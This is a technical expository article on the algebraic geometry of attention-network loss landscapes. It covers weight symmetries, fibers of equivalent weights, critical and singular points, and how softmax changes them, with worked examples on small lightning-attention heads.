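# Loss landscapes of attention networks: symmetries, equivalent weights and what they mean for understanding training

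## Attention weights, the functions they compute and the loss

A neural network computes a function determined by its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a set of examples. The loss landscape is the graph of the loss over all possible settings of the weights. One can picture it as terrain with one horizontal direction for each weight.

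Transformers, including today's large language models, are attention networks. Many different weight settings of an attention network compute exactly the same function and so have the same loss. A lowest point of the loss landscape therefore lies in a flat valley of equally good settings, and there are often separate copies of that valley elsewhere. This matters to anyone who reads a mechanism out of trained weights, compares two trained networks or asks why training ended where it did, because only some differences between weights change what the network computes. Kathlén Kohn, a mathematician at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and her coauthors have worked out much of the exact theory.

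### One attention head

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, each represented by a vector of d numbers. The vectors x₁, ..., x_t are the columns of a matrix X. Attention is the step in which information passes between tokens. In the original design (Vaswani et al., 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*), every token has a query, a key and a value, and the output for a token is a weighted sum of all the values. A value gets a large weight when its key matches the token's query.

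One such unit is a head, and it has three weight matrices: Q and K with a rows and d columns, and V with d′ rows and d columns. Token i has the query Qxᵢ, and token j has the key Kxⱼ and the value Vxⱼ. The match between them is the dot product of key and query, the score

sᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀ KᵀQ xᵢ.

Softmax then turns the scores of token i into positive weights that sum to one, by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

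yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by √a, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and push softmax into regions where its slope is close to zero. This constant does not affect the geometry, because it can be absorbed into Q or K.

Lightning attention, also called linear attention, leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention*, cover both versions with a single definition that has a slot for a "score transformation": softmax in the slot gives ordinary attention, and the identity gives lightning attention. In matrix form the lightning version is

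φ(X) = V X Xᵀ KᵀQ X.

Lightning self-attention is named for its speed. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) point out in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while for softmax attention it grows with the square of the length. The growth is linear because one can multiply out X Xᵀ first, which gives a d × d matrix however long the sequence is. The important point for the theory is that X occurs three times in the formula, so every output number is a cubic polynomial in the input numbers. Its coefficients are sums of products of an entry of V and an entry of KᵀQ.

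For example, suppose the two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights are K = [1 0; 1 1], Q = [2 1; 0 1] and V the identity, where semicolons separate matrix rows. The keys are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the queries are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The first token has score 2 with itself and 0 with the second token. The second token has score 2 with the first and 1 with itself. Lightning attention outputs (2, 0) and (2, 1), while softmax attention outputs roughly (0.88, 0.12) and (0.73, 0.27).

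### From weights to function to loss

Two spaces need separate names. Weight space is the set of all settings of the network's weights. Function space is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its weights vary; the literature often calls it the neuromanifold, although it can have edges, creases and self-crossings that a smooth manifold does not have. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, write the loss as a composition of two maps:

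weight space → function space → numbers.

The architecture alone determines the first map. The data and the choice of error measure enter only in the second.

Two weight settings are equivalent if they compute the same function on every input. Equivalent settings have the same loss on any dataset, because the loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute. The set of all settings equivalent to a given one is its fiber. A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that never changes the function, so it keeps every setting within its own fiber. Fibers also limit what anyone can learn about a network by observing its behavior. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) states that one can infer a property of the weights from the function only if the property has the same value at every point of the fiber.

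The basic symmetry of attention is visible in the formulas. Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention matrix A = KᵀQ. Take any invertible matrix C with a rows and columns, and replace K by CK and Q by C⁻ᵀQ, where C⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new product is KᵀCᵀC⁻ᵀQ = KᵀQ, the old one. With C = [1 1; 0 1], and so C⁻ᵀ = [1 0; −1 1], the example becomes:

| | K | Q | A = KᵀQ |
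|---|---|---|---|
| Before | [1 0; 1 1] | [2 1; 0 1] | [2 2; 0 1] |
| After | [2 1; 1 1] | [2 1; −2 0] | [2 2; 0 1] |

The first token's query has changed from (2, 0) to (2, −2) and its key from (1, 1) to (2, 1), but their dot product is still 2. All the other scores are also unchanged, and so are the outputs, with or without softmax. Someone who compared only the query vectors would find a difference that doesn't affect what the head computes.

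Henry and colleagues prove that generically no other pairs K and Q have the same product. "Generically" means for all weights except a negligible set defined by polynomial equations; here it requires that A has rank a, the highest its factors allow when a ≤ d. At this rank, the rows of Q and of any other Q′ in a pair with the same product span the same space as the rows of A, so Q′ = DQ for exactly one invertible D. Cancelling Q from KᵀQ = K′ᵀDQ gives K′ = D⁻ᵀK, which is the symmetry above with C = D⁻ᵀ. When A has lower rank, the fiber can be larger. For example, if K = 0, every Q gives the same function.

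The a² entries of C can vary freely and continuously, so the symmetry produces a² independent flat directions in weight space, along which the loss does not change. In the original transformer a was 64, so each head had 4,096 flat directions. In the example, C = [1 s; 0 1] gives one of them. The matrices become K = [1+s s; 1 1] and Q = [2 1; −2s 1−s], and as s varies over all real numbers they trace a straight line through weight space on which the function stays the same. Such lines and surfaces pass through every weight setting, whether its loss is high or low.

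The invariance has one practical exception, the penalty on the size of the weights that many training recipes add to the loss. This penalty depends on the weights themselves rather than on the function they compute. The squared entries of K and Q sum to 9 before the transformation and 16 after it, so a penalty on squared weights is lower for the first setting, although both heads compute the same function.

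### Where training stops

Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and takes a small step against it. The update is θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of all the weights and η is the step size. Letting the step size shrink to zero gives the continuous version, gradient flow: dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The loss is constant along a fiber, so wherever the fiber is smooth, the gradient is perpendicular to it.

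A critical point is a weight setting where the gradient is zero. It is a fixed point of gradient descent, meaning that the next update leaves the weights unchanged. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. It is a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training can slow down for a long time near a saddle before moving away.

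The simplest lightning head shows most of what can happen. Let there be one token consisting of one number x, so that the weights are three numbers v, k and q and the function is vkq·x³. Train it on a single example, input 1 and target 1, with squared error:

L = (vkq − 1)².

The slopes of the loss with respect to v, k and q are 2(vkq − 1) times kq, vq and vk, respectively. All three are zero when vkq = 1, and the points satisfying this equation are the global minima and form one fiber. The slopes are also all zero when at least two of the weights are zero. At these points the network computes the zero function, the loss is 1, and each point is a saddle. For example, starting from v = 1 and k = q = 0, moving k and q slightly in the same direction lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it.

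The setting v = 1, k = 1, q = 0 also computes the zero function, so it is equivalent to the saddle just described, but its gradient is not zero and training moves away from it at once. Equivalent weights always have equal loss, but one can be a critical point while another is not. This cannot happen when a symmetry such as K → CK, Q → C⁻ᵀQ connects the two settings, because an invertible symmetry of this type maps the landscape onto itself and takes saddles to saddles and minima to minima. The difference arises in fibers like that of the zero function, which contain settings that no such symmetry connects.

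Trager and colleagues call a critical point pure if its function is already a critical point of the loss in function space, in which case every equivalent setting is critical too. They call it spurious if the gradient is zero only because of how the weights parametrize the functions. In the example, function space is the line of all functions c·x³ with loss (c − 1)², whose only critical point is c = 1, so the saddles at c = 0 are spurious. Trager and colleagues also prove that a critical point must be a saddle if equivalent settings that are not critical lie arbitrarily close to it. If it were a local minimum, any close enough equivalent setting would have the same loss and so also be a local minimum, which is impossible where the gradient is not zero. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) still listed describing the spurious critical points of attention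 networks in general as an open problem.

### Three kinds of multiplicity

When two training runs end at different weights, there are three possibilities, and the one-number head has an example of each.

- Different weights, same function: (v, k, q) = (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, ½) both compute x³.
- Different functions, same loss: the zero function and 2x³ miss the target by the same amount in opposite directions, so both have loss 1.
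- Stopping points with different losses: the saddle at (1, 0, 0) has loss 1, and the minimum at (1, 1, 1) has loss 0.

The first depends only on the architecture and holds for every dataset. A continuous symmetry, as with C, gives connected valleys, while a discrete one, such as swapping two heads of a larger network, gives separate copies. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish such symmetries of the function from looser ones that preserve only the loss, or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. Their example of a symmetry of the loss is a linear network f(x) = Wx whose training objective depends only on dot products between outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the objective.

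Scarce data is probably the more common reason for different functions to share a loss. Suppose every token in the training set of a two-dimensional lightning head is the vector (1, 0). Then only the top-left entry of A affects the outputs on the training set. The other three entries can take any value without changing the loss, although they greatly change the function on other inputs. *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation for polynomial models with squared error. When there are fewer examples than a general polynomial of the relevant degree has coefficients, the data no longer determine a single target function, and the global minima can form a continuum even in function space. Such a valley looks like a symmetry in weight space, but more data can remove it, which is not true of the valley that C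 produces.

### Why polynomial networks come first

A lightning head is a polynomial, so a finite list of coefficients describes its function completely, and its function space is a shape in a finite-dimensional space. Kohn points out in her lecture slides, *Neuroalgebraic Geometry*, that among ordinary layered networks only those with polynomial activation functions have this property. Polynomial equations and inequalities also describe the shape exactly. For example, a head with a = d = 2, two tokens and one output number per token has ten weights, and its functions form a five-dimensional set inside the 40-dimensional space of all cubic maps of that format. In suitable coordinates, six numbers are enough to specify a function, and one equation and two inequalities pick out the functions that the head can compute.

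Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues propose the name neuroalgebraic geometry for the study of such shapes. They aim to connect geometric properties to aspects of learning. The dimension of function space bears on how much data a model needs, and fibers bear on what the function determines about the weights. Singular points, where function space is not smooth, bear on which solutions training favors.

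They acknowledge that practical networks rarely use polynomial activations, but reply that polynomials can approximate any continuous network as closely as one likes, provided that weights and inputs stay within bounds. This is correct, but it does not show how much of the geometry carries over. For example, doubling A and halving V leaves a lightning head unchanged, but with softmax it changes the first output in the two-token example from about (0.88, 0.12) to about (0.49, 0.01). Henry and colleagues prove that one softmax layer has no such rescaling, so the two versions have different sets of equivalent weights, although both have the symmetry under C. In other slides, *The Geometry of Attention Networks and Polynomial Networks*, Kohn lists as an open question which properties carry over from polynomial networks to arbitrary ones. Konda answered much of this question for equivalent weights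 in October 2026, with a proof that covers stacked softmax layers.

The lightning models also leave out parts of a working transformer besides softmax. Henry and colleagues mention skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and multiple heads side by side. They expect skip connections to break the rescaling symmetry, and multiple heads to add new symmetries, since one can permute the heads. Adding either would keep an attention network polynomial. The models also lack the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention in the design of Vaswani and colleagues, and the normalization after each layer.

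## One attention layer without softmax: all weights that give the same function

A lightning head depends on its queries and keys only through the attention matrix A = KᵀQ, so the remaining task is to find all pairs (A, V) that compute the same function. One freedom is the rescaling from the previous section: replacing A by λA and V by V/λ leaves the function unchanged for any nonzero number λ. Henry and colleagues prove that generic weights have no other freedom. Their theorem holds for sequences of at least two tokens and also covers the exceptional weights:

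- If A or V is zero, the head computes the zero function, and the fiber consists of all pairs in which A or V is zero.
- If A and V both have rank one, the fiber consists of the rescalings of (A, V) and the rescalings of one other pair, in which a part of A and a part of V have changed places.
- In every other case, the fiber consists of the rescalings of (A, V) alone.

### How the function reveals the weights

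The proof rests on the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, factor in only one way. Take two tokens and look at the output for the first. Some of its terms contain the second token twice and the first token once. Together these terms are

V x₂ (x₂ᵀA x₁).

Let vₙ be the nth row of V and aₘ the mth column of A. In the nth output number, the factor in front of the mth entry of x₁ is

(vₙ·x₂)(aₘ·x₂),

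a product of two linear polynomials in x₂. Linear polynomials do not factor further, so the product determines both of them up to constants. It does not show which one comes from V and which from A.

If A has rank two or more, it has two columns, say a₁ and a₂, that are not multiples of each other. For any nonzero row vₙ of V, the products (vₙ·x₂)(a₁·x₂) and (vₙ·x₂)(a₂·x₂) then have exactly one linear factor in common, vₙ·x₂. This factor determines vₙ up to a constant, then the columns of A up to the inverse constant, and then all the other rows of V. In the two-token example of the previous section, A = [2 2; 0 1] has the columns (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the first row of V is (1, 0). With x₂ = (r, s), the two products are 2r² and r(2r + s), and their common factor r gives the row (1, 0). If V has rank two or more, the same argument works with rows and columns exchanged.

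Henry and colleagues start instead from the terms that contain only one token, and they take xᵀAx to be irreducible whenever A has rank above one. This is not always true. For example, A = [1 0; 0 −1] has rank two, but with x = (r, s), xᵀAx = r² − s² = (r − s)(r + s). The theorem still holds, because the mixed terms are enough to prove it. Alexandr and colleagues use the mixed terms to describe the function space. For each output number, a head amounts to d quadratic polynomials with a common linear factor, whose remaining factors span a space of dimension at most a. This description is the same for every sequence length of two or more, so longer sequences provide no more information about a head than pairs of tokens do.

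Single-token inputs determine less about A, because the output depends on A only through xᵀAx. For example, the matrices [2 2; 0 1] and [2 1; 1 1] both give 2r² + 2rs + s² when x = (r, s), but they give different functions on two-token inputs.

### When matching and copying change places

Suppose now that A and V both have rank one. Then A = k⊗q and V = h⊗v, where k⊗q is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the ith entry of k times the jth entry of q. Token j contributes

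h (v·xⱼ)(k·xⱼ)(q·xᵢ)

to the output for token i. The number k·xⱼ is what the head matches on, and v·xⱼ is what it copies. The number q·xᵢ sets how strongly token i responds, and h is the direction of the result. Since v·xⱼ and k·xⱼ enter only through their product, exchanging v and k does not change the function.

For example, let k = (1, 0), q = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), with one output number per token and h = 1. The tokens are (1, 2) and (3, 1).

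| | Original head | Swapped head |
|---|---|---|
| A | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 0] |
| V | [0 1] | [1 0] |
| Scores of token 1 with tokens 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| Values of tokens 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Output for token 1 | 1·2 + 3·1 = 5 | 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 |
| Output for token 2 | 3·2 + 9·1 = 15 | 6·1 + 3·3 = 15 |

The original head matches on the first entry of a token and copies the second, and the swapped head does the reverse. Token 1 attends mostly to token 2 in the original head and mostly to itself in the swapped head. Both heads give the same output for every input, but a researcher who inferred the mechanism from the attention scores would reach opposite conclusions about them.

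If v is a multiple of k, the swap amounts to a rescaling. Otherwise, no rescaling turns one head into the other, so the swap gives a separate copy of the valley. Rank-one pairs are a negligible share of all weights if tokens have at least two entries and either a or d′ is at least two. In a head with a = 1 and one output number, such as the one in the table, all weights that give a nonzero function have a swapped partner.

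### The dimension of the function space

The number of flat directions now follows by counting. The matrices K and Q have ad entries each and V has dd′, which makes 2ad + dd′ weights. For a at most d, the query-key symmetry accounts for a² flat directions at generic weights, and the rescaling of A against V adds one more. The dimension of the function space is what remains:

2ad + dd′ − a² − 1.

If a is larger than d, the rank of A has no limit below d, and the dimension is d² + dd′ − 1.

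| Head | Weights | Dimension of function space | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 2, d′ = 1, a = 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| d = d′ = 64, a = 8 | 5,120 | 5,055 | 65 |
| d = d′ = 64, a = 64 | 12,288 | 8,191 | 4,097 |

Only a small fraction of the weights is redundant when a is much smaller than d, but a third are redundant when the two are equal. Henry and colleagues therefore argue that the dimension is a better guide to how many examples a model needs than the number of weights is. The theorem they cite covers yes-or-no classifiers and uses a combinatorial notion of dimension, so it applies here only by analogy.

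### Limits, edges and crossings

Henry and colleagues also prove that the function space of one layer is closed, meaning that if a sequence of functions the head can compute converges, the head can compute the limit too. One way to see this is to scale A and V to length one and put the remaining factor in a constant c. Pairs of such matrices form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence converges. Neither matrix is zero in the limit, so the limit pair computes a nonzero function. The constants must then converge too, and the limit pair with the limiting constant computes the limit function.

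This means that if the functions along a training run converge, their limit is a function the architecture can compute. It also guarantees that a best head exists when the data are rich enough for squared error to measure the distance to a single target function, because a closed set has a point nearest to any given target. It does not guarantee that a run converges or that its limit is the best head. The weights can also grow without bound while the function stays the same, since λ can be arbitrarily large.

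With scarce data, there may be no best head. Suppose a = 1, tokens have two entries, the output is one number, and we train on two sequences. The first consists of (1, 0) and (0, 0), with target outputs 1 and 0. The second consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with target outputs 0 and 1. The weights k = (1, 1), v = (1, ε − 1) and q = (1, 1/ε) match every target except one, where the output is ε instead of 0. The loss is therefore ε², which can be arbitrarily small, but no head reaches zero loss. On the second sequence, both outputs have the same factor Σⱼ (v·xⱼ)(k·xⱼ), and the target 1 requires this factor to be nonzero. The target 0 then forces the first entry of q to be zero, which makes the first output on the first sequence 0 instead of 1. As ε shrinks, the functions grow without bound in a direction that the data do not constrain, which can happen even though the set of functions is closed.

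The function space also has an edge at the heads with A = k⊗q and V = h⊗k, which use the same vector k for matching and copying. To see why, replace the product (v·x)(k·x) by r² + cs², where x = (r, s). For negative c this factors into two different real linear polynomials. At the edge, c = 0, both factors equal r. For positive c the factors are complex, so no real head computes the corresponding function, although that function satisfies every polynomial equation that holds throughout the function space.

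Singular points have more tangent directions than the space has dimensions. According to the same theorem, they are the functions for which the rank of A times the rank of V is at most one. In the smallest model, with d = a = 2 and one output number, Marchetti and colleagues find that the singular points form a four-dimensional set inside the five-dimensional function space, and that the edge is a three-dimensional part of this set. Most of the singular points come from the swap, because a rank-one function with different k and v is given by two separate weight settings, and the function space crosses itself there, with one sheet for each setting.

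This list of singular points is complete for a = 1 and for a ≥ d, but not for 1 < a < d. If A has rank below a, adding a small multiple of any rank-one matrix keeps its rank within the limit, and such changes span all d² directions of matrix space. For d = d′ = 64 and a = 8, a typical function with an A of rank seven has 8,191 tangent directions in a space of dimension 5,055, so it is singular. The published proof uses a criterion that requires the set of allowed matrices A to be smooth, which it is not at matrices of lower rank. The correction makes the set of singular points much larger. In this example, the rank-one functions form a set of dimension 253, while those in which A has rank at most seven form one of dimension 4,942.

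### Do singular points attract training?

Henry and colleagues suggest that their result could explain a bias of attention towards "(extremely) low-rank functions". They draw on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same function. On their reading, singular points often attract training, but they do not prove a theorem about how attention trains. Even if singular points did attract training, the longer list would imply a pull towards any rank below a, which is much weaker than a pull towards rank one.

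In singular learning theory, a weight setting is singular if some direction in weight space leaves the function unchanged to first order. Every setting of a lightning head has such directions, at least 65 in the example, so every setting is singular in this sense. A narrower definition counts only settings where the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the function's coefficients with respect to the weights, has lower rank than usual. For the pair (A, V), Henry and colleagues show that this happens only at the edge. At a crossing with different k and v, the Jacobian has its usual rank, and the gradient depends only on the sheet that training is on.

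In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) examine whether singular points coincide with points where training can stop. They study two architectures, neither of them attention, whose activation functions are generic polynomials of high degree. They call a set of weight settings critically exposed if it contains a critical point of the squared-error loss for a non-negligible range of target functions.

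For multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or fully connected networks, they prove that only finitely many weight settings give the same generic function. The proof requires a polynomial activation of sufficiently high degree. For three layers of weights and hidden layers of width two, their explicit bound on this degree exceeds 100 billion, though they expect it to be very loose. They also prove that subnetworks, in which some neurons have no outgoing weights, give singular points under certain conditions on the widths and the activation. If these neurons' incoming weights are also zero, and the activation is zero at zero, the subnetworks are critically exposed. This is because the loss's slope with respect to each incoming weight has an outgoing weight as a factor, and its slope with respect to each outgoing weight has the neuron's output as a factor. These factors are all zero, so a critical point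 of the smaller network is also a critical point of the larger one.

In convolutional networks, which slide a small filter along the input, almost every function has, by contrast, exactly one weight setting. Apart from the zero function, which both results leave out, the singular points are all self-crossings and come from subnetworks with shorter filters. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that these subnetworks are not critically exposed, so a function can be singular and simple without training tending to stop there.

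Singular functions are also not always simple. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) gives an example in an MLP with two hidden layers of two neurons and squaring as the activation. One of its singular functions has the outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². Because (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)², the network can build both outputs either from (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² or from (x² + y²)² and (2xy)². These two weight settings are inequivalent, and neither has an idle or duplicate neuron. Graziani leaves open whether such points are critically exposed.

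The most recent argument for a bias relies instead on the rank of the Jacobian. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues prove in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) that this rank drops exactly at subnetworks in MLPs whose activation is a single high power. Singular learning theory predicts a preference for parameter settings with a low local learning coefficient, which equals half the rank if a certain quadratic approximation is exact. Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this link are not rigorous and that they do not analyze the training dynamics.

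Attention's crossings resemble those of convolutional networks. If A is unrestricted and one adjusts A and V directly, rank-one functions with different k and v are not critically exposed. But training adjusts K and Q rather than A itself, so the argument for MLPs also applies. A is the sum of kᵢ⊗qᵢ, where kᵢ and qᵢ are the ith rows of K and Q. If both rows are zero, changing only one of them leaves A unchanged, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each row is zero. Adding a zero row to both K and Q therefore turns any critical point of a head with a − 1 rows into a critical point of a head with a rows. Low-rank critical points thus exist for a wide range of targets.

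These low-rank points are usually saddles, however. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A. Moving both zero rows slightly, to kᵢ and qᵢ, changes the loss by about kᵢᵀG qᵢ, which can have either sign unless G is zero. The simplest example is the saddle at (1, 0, 0) in the one-number head. Training may slow down near such a point, but it stays there permanently only if raising the rank would give no first-order improvement or if something else keeps it there. The noise from training on random batches could do this, since Shahverdi and colleagues note that it can make even saddles attracting in a probabilistic sense. A penalty on squared weights could too, but it favors low rank for reasons unrelated to singular points. The geometry explains why a head can stall at low-rank points, but a bias towards ending there remains unproven.

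### What softmax changes

Softmax removes both the swap and the rescaling. Henry and colleagues prove that, for sequences of at least two tokens, if the layer's function with softmax is nonzero, it determines A and V uniquely, whatever their ranks. The proof works for any normalization that applies a positive, one-to-one function to each score and then divides by the total, provided the function equals 1 at zero.

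Three kinds of input are enough to recover the weights. If all tokens are the same vector x, the attention weights sum to one, so the output is Vx, which determines V. If all tokens except the first are zero, the output for the first token is a multiple of Vx₁, and the factor determines x₁ᵀA x₁. If the first token is x₁ and all the others equal x₂, the output determines x₂ᵀA x₁ and so the rest of A.

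With softmax, the original head in the table and the swapped head already differ on the first of these inputs. When every token is (1, 2), the original outputs 2 and the swapped head outputs 1. On the sequence (1, 2), (3, 1), where both lightning heads gave 5 for the first token, the softmax versions give about 1.12 and 1.54. No nonzero function now has two pairs (A, V), so the crossings that the swap produced also disappear.

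The fiber of the zero function is still large, but smaller than before. It now consists of the weights with V = 0 and any A, because a head with A = 0 averages the values of all tokens instead of outputting zero. For generic weights, the function space gains one dimension because the rescaling symmetry no longer holds. For the head with d = d′ = 64 and a = 8, the function space has 5,056 dimensions, and the 64 remaining flat directions all come from the query-key symmetry.

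## The smallest attention model: every point where training can stop

The ten-weight head from the earlier sections is small enough for an almost complete map of its loss landscape. It reads two tokens of two numbers each. K and Q are 2 × 2 matrices, and V is a single row v, so the head outputs one number per token. Marchetti and colleagues computed the critical points of its squared error in function space, for generic training sets of every size. Training can stop at any weights that compute these functions, and also at critical points that exist only because of how the weights parametrize the functions.

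### Two quadratic polynomials with a common factor

Write the tokens as xⱼ = (rⱼ, sⱼ), let a₁ and a₂ be the columns of A, and define

q₁(x) = (v·x)(a₁·x) and q₂(x) = (v·x)(a₂·x).

Multiplying out the formula for lightning attention gives the output for token i:

yᵢ = rᵢ (q₁(x₁) + q₁(x₂)) + sᵢ (q₂(x₁) + q₂(x₂)).

The head's function therefore depends only on the six coefficients of

q₁ = c₁r² + c₂rs + c₃s² and q₂ = c₄r² + c₅rs + c₆s².

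The 40 coefficients of a general cubic map reduce to six. Only ten of the 20 cubic terms in four input numbers can occur in one output, and Alexandr and colleagues find four linear equations among those ten coefficients. The second output repeats the coefficients of the first.

Six numbers specify the function, but not every choice of six comes from a head, because q₁ and q₂ must share the linear factor v·x. Suppose q₁ = ℓm₁ and q₂ = ℓm₂, where ℓ, m₁ and m₂ are linear. Then m₂q₁ = m₁q₂, so the four cubic polynomials rq₁, sq₁, rq₂ and sq₂ are linearly dependent. Each of them has four coefficients, and the 4 × 4 determinant of these coefficients must be zero. Conversely, if the determinant is zero, there is a relation m₂q₁ = m₁q₂, and unique factorization forces q₁ and q₂ to share a factor. This determinant is the resultant of the two polynomials. Setting it to zero gives

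(c₁c₆ − c₃c₄)² = (c₁c₅ − c₂c₄)(c₂c₆ − c₃c₅).

Substituting the weights also explains the equation, and Alexandr and colleagues generalize this explanation to larger heads. With v = (v₁, v₂), the three brackets equal v₁v₂ det A, v₁² det A and v₂² det A, so the equation reduces to (v₁v₂)² = v₁²v₂². One equation in six unknowns leaves five dimensions, as the dimension formula predicts.

The common factor also has to be real. If two real quadratics share a complex linear factor, they share its conjugate too, so both are multiples of one quadratic without real factors, like the functions just beyond the edge of the function space. Two inequalities exclude this case:

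c₂² ≥ 4c₁c₃ and c₅² ≥ 4c₄c₆.

These conditions require q₁ and q₂ each to split into real linear factors. They matter only where q₁ and q₂ are multiples of each other, which happens when A has rank at most one. The functions where this happens form the singular part of the function space. Everywhere else, the common factor of q₁ and q₂ is automatically real.

### Squared error as a distance

Each output is a linear function of the coefficient vector c = (c₁, ..., c₆), so the squared error on a training set is a quadratic polynomial in c. Completing the square gives

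loss = (c − u)ᵀ H (c − u) + constant.

The matrix H depends only on the training inputs. The target point u is the coefficient vector that would fit best if q₁ and q₂ did not have to share a common factor. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the point of function space closest to u, with distance measured by H.

One training example consists of two tokens and two target outputs. If the tokens are not multiples of each other, the two outputs determine the sums q₁(x₁) + q₁(x₂) and q₂(x₁) + q₂(x₂), and nothing else about c. Three generic examples therefore determine all six coefficients. With two examples, c can move in two independent directions without changing any training output. With one example, it can move in four. These directions span the kernel of H. The distance is then degenerate, meaning that different functions can be at distance zero from each other.

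### Why the counts include complex points

The number of critical points of a distance usually depends on the target u. On an ellipse in the plane, the distance to u has four critical points if u lies inside a certain diamond-shaped curve around the center, and two if u lies outside it. When u crosses the curve outwards, two real critical points merge and become a complex pair, so the count over the complex numbers is four on both sides.

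Jan Draisma and coauthors defined this stable count in *The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* (2013). For any set given by polynomial equations, the Euclidean distance degree is the number of complex critical points on its smooth part for a generic target. Marchetti and colleagues confirm that a solver has found every complex solution by comparing the number found with the degree. Discarding the non-real solutions then leaves the complete list of real critical points, which are the only ones training can reach because the weights are real numbers.

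The degree also depends on how one measures distance. A circle has degree two for ordinary distance and four for a generic quadratic distance, which in effect turns the circle into an ellipse. Special targets can have infinitely many critical points. For example, every point of a circle is critical for the distance to its center. *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds all such targets.

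### The two regimes of the main theorem

The main theorem of Marchetti and colleagues covers degenerate distances on any set defined by polynomial equations. It compares the dimension of the kernel with the codimension of the set, which is the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the set.

If the kernel has the smaller dimension, a generic problem has finitely many critical points, as with a nondegenerate distance. Projecting the set along the kernel discards the part of each function that the data do not determine, and the critical points correspond one to one to those of the projected set.

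If the kernel's dimension is equal or larger, there are two types of critical point. The first are smooth points with zero loss, which differ from u only by a kernel direction. The others, at most finitely many, lie on the ramification locus, where the projection along the kernel folds the set and the tangent space contains more kernel directions than at a typical point. For example, suppose the set is a sphere and the projection is straight down onto the floor. The ramification locus is the equator, which projects to the rim of a disk. If u projects to a point inside the disk, two points of the sphere lie directly above or below u and have zero loss. If u projects to a point outside it, no real point has zero loss, and the best point is on the equator. Marchetti and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the ramification locus, which depends on the kernel but not on u.

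The attention model has codimension one, so even a single undetermined direction puts it in the second regime. For generic quadratic distances, the numbers of critical points are:

- 14 isolated points if nothing is undetermined;
- 14 isolated points if one direction is undetermined, of which four have zero loss and ten lie on the ramification locus;
- a curve of zero-loss points and four isolated points on the ramification locus if two directions are undetermined;
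- only zero-loss points if three or more are.

A real training loss, however, is not generic in this sense. Each example applies the same measurement to q₁ and q₂, the sum over its two tokens, so the undetermined directions always come in pairs. The entries of H also repeat in fixed patterns because they all come from products of the same few input numbers. Marchetti and colleagues therefore computed the critical points for squared error separately, using the computer algebra system Macaulay2.

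### One, two, and three or more examples

The table gives the complex critical points for generic training sets. The last column gives the number of critical points of the loss restricted to the singular part.

| Training examples | Undetermined directions | Critical points on the smooth part | Critical points within the singular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 2 | a curve and two lines | 6 lines |
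| 1 | 4 | a three-dimensional set | 2 planes |

The curve, the three-dimensional set and one of the two planes have zero loss. The loss is constant along each of the two lines, each of the six lines and the other plane, and for generic targets it is not zero. With three or more examples, none of the points fits a generic target exactly, because u has six free coordinates and the function space has only five dimensions.

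The middle column for one and two examples can be checked by hand. Let S = XXᵀ for a training sequence X, and let e be the vector of its two output errors. The slope of the loss with respect to A is the sum over all examples of

2 Sv ⊗ Xe.

On the smooth part, v is not zero, and for generic inputs X and S are invertible. With one example, the slope can therefore vanish only if e = 0, so every smooth critical function has zero loss. With two examples, the two terms can also cancel, but only if S₁v and S₂v are parallel. This happens for exactly two directions of v, each of which gives one of the two lines. Both directions are real because S₁ and S₂ are positive definite.

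For example, take the following training set:

| | Tokens | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| First sequence | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |
| Second sequence | (1, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 and 8 |

Zero loss requires c₁ = 1, c₃ = 0, c₄ = 0 and c₆ = 1, but does not fix c₂ or c₅. The resultant equation then reduces to c₂c₅ = 1, a hyperbola. Its points are the heads with v = (1, c) and A = [1 0; 0 1/c] for nonzero c. These heads all fit the training set perfectly but are different functions. On the new sequence (1, 1), (0, 1), the output for the first token is 3 + c + 1/c, which is 5 for c = 1 and 1 for c = −1.

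The two lines in this example are:

| v | A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | [1 3.4; z 0] | 7.2 |
| (0, 1) | [0 z; 5/17 1] | 9/17, or about 0.53 |

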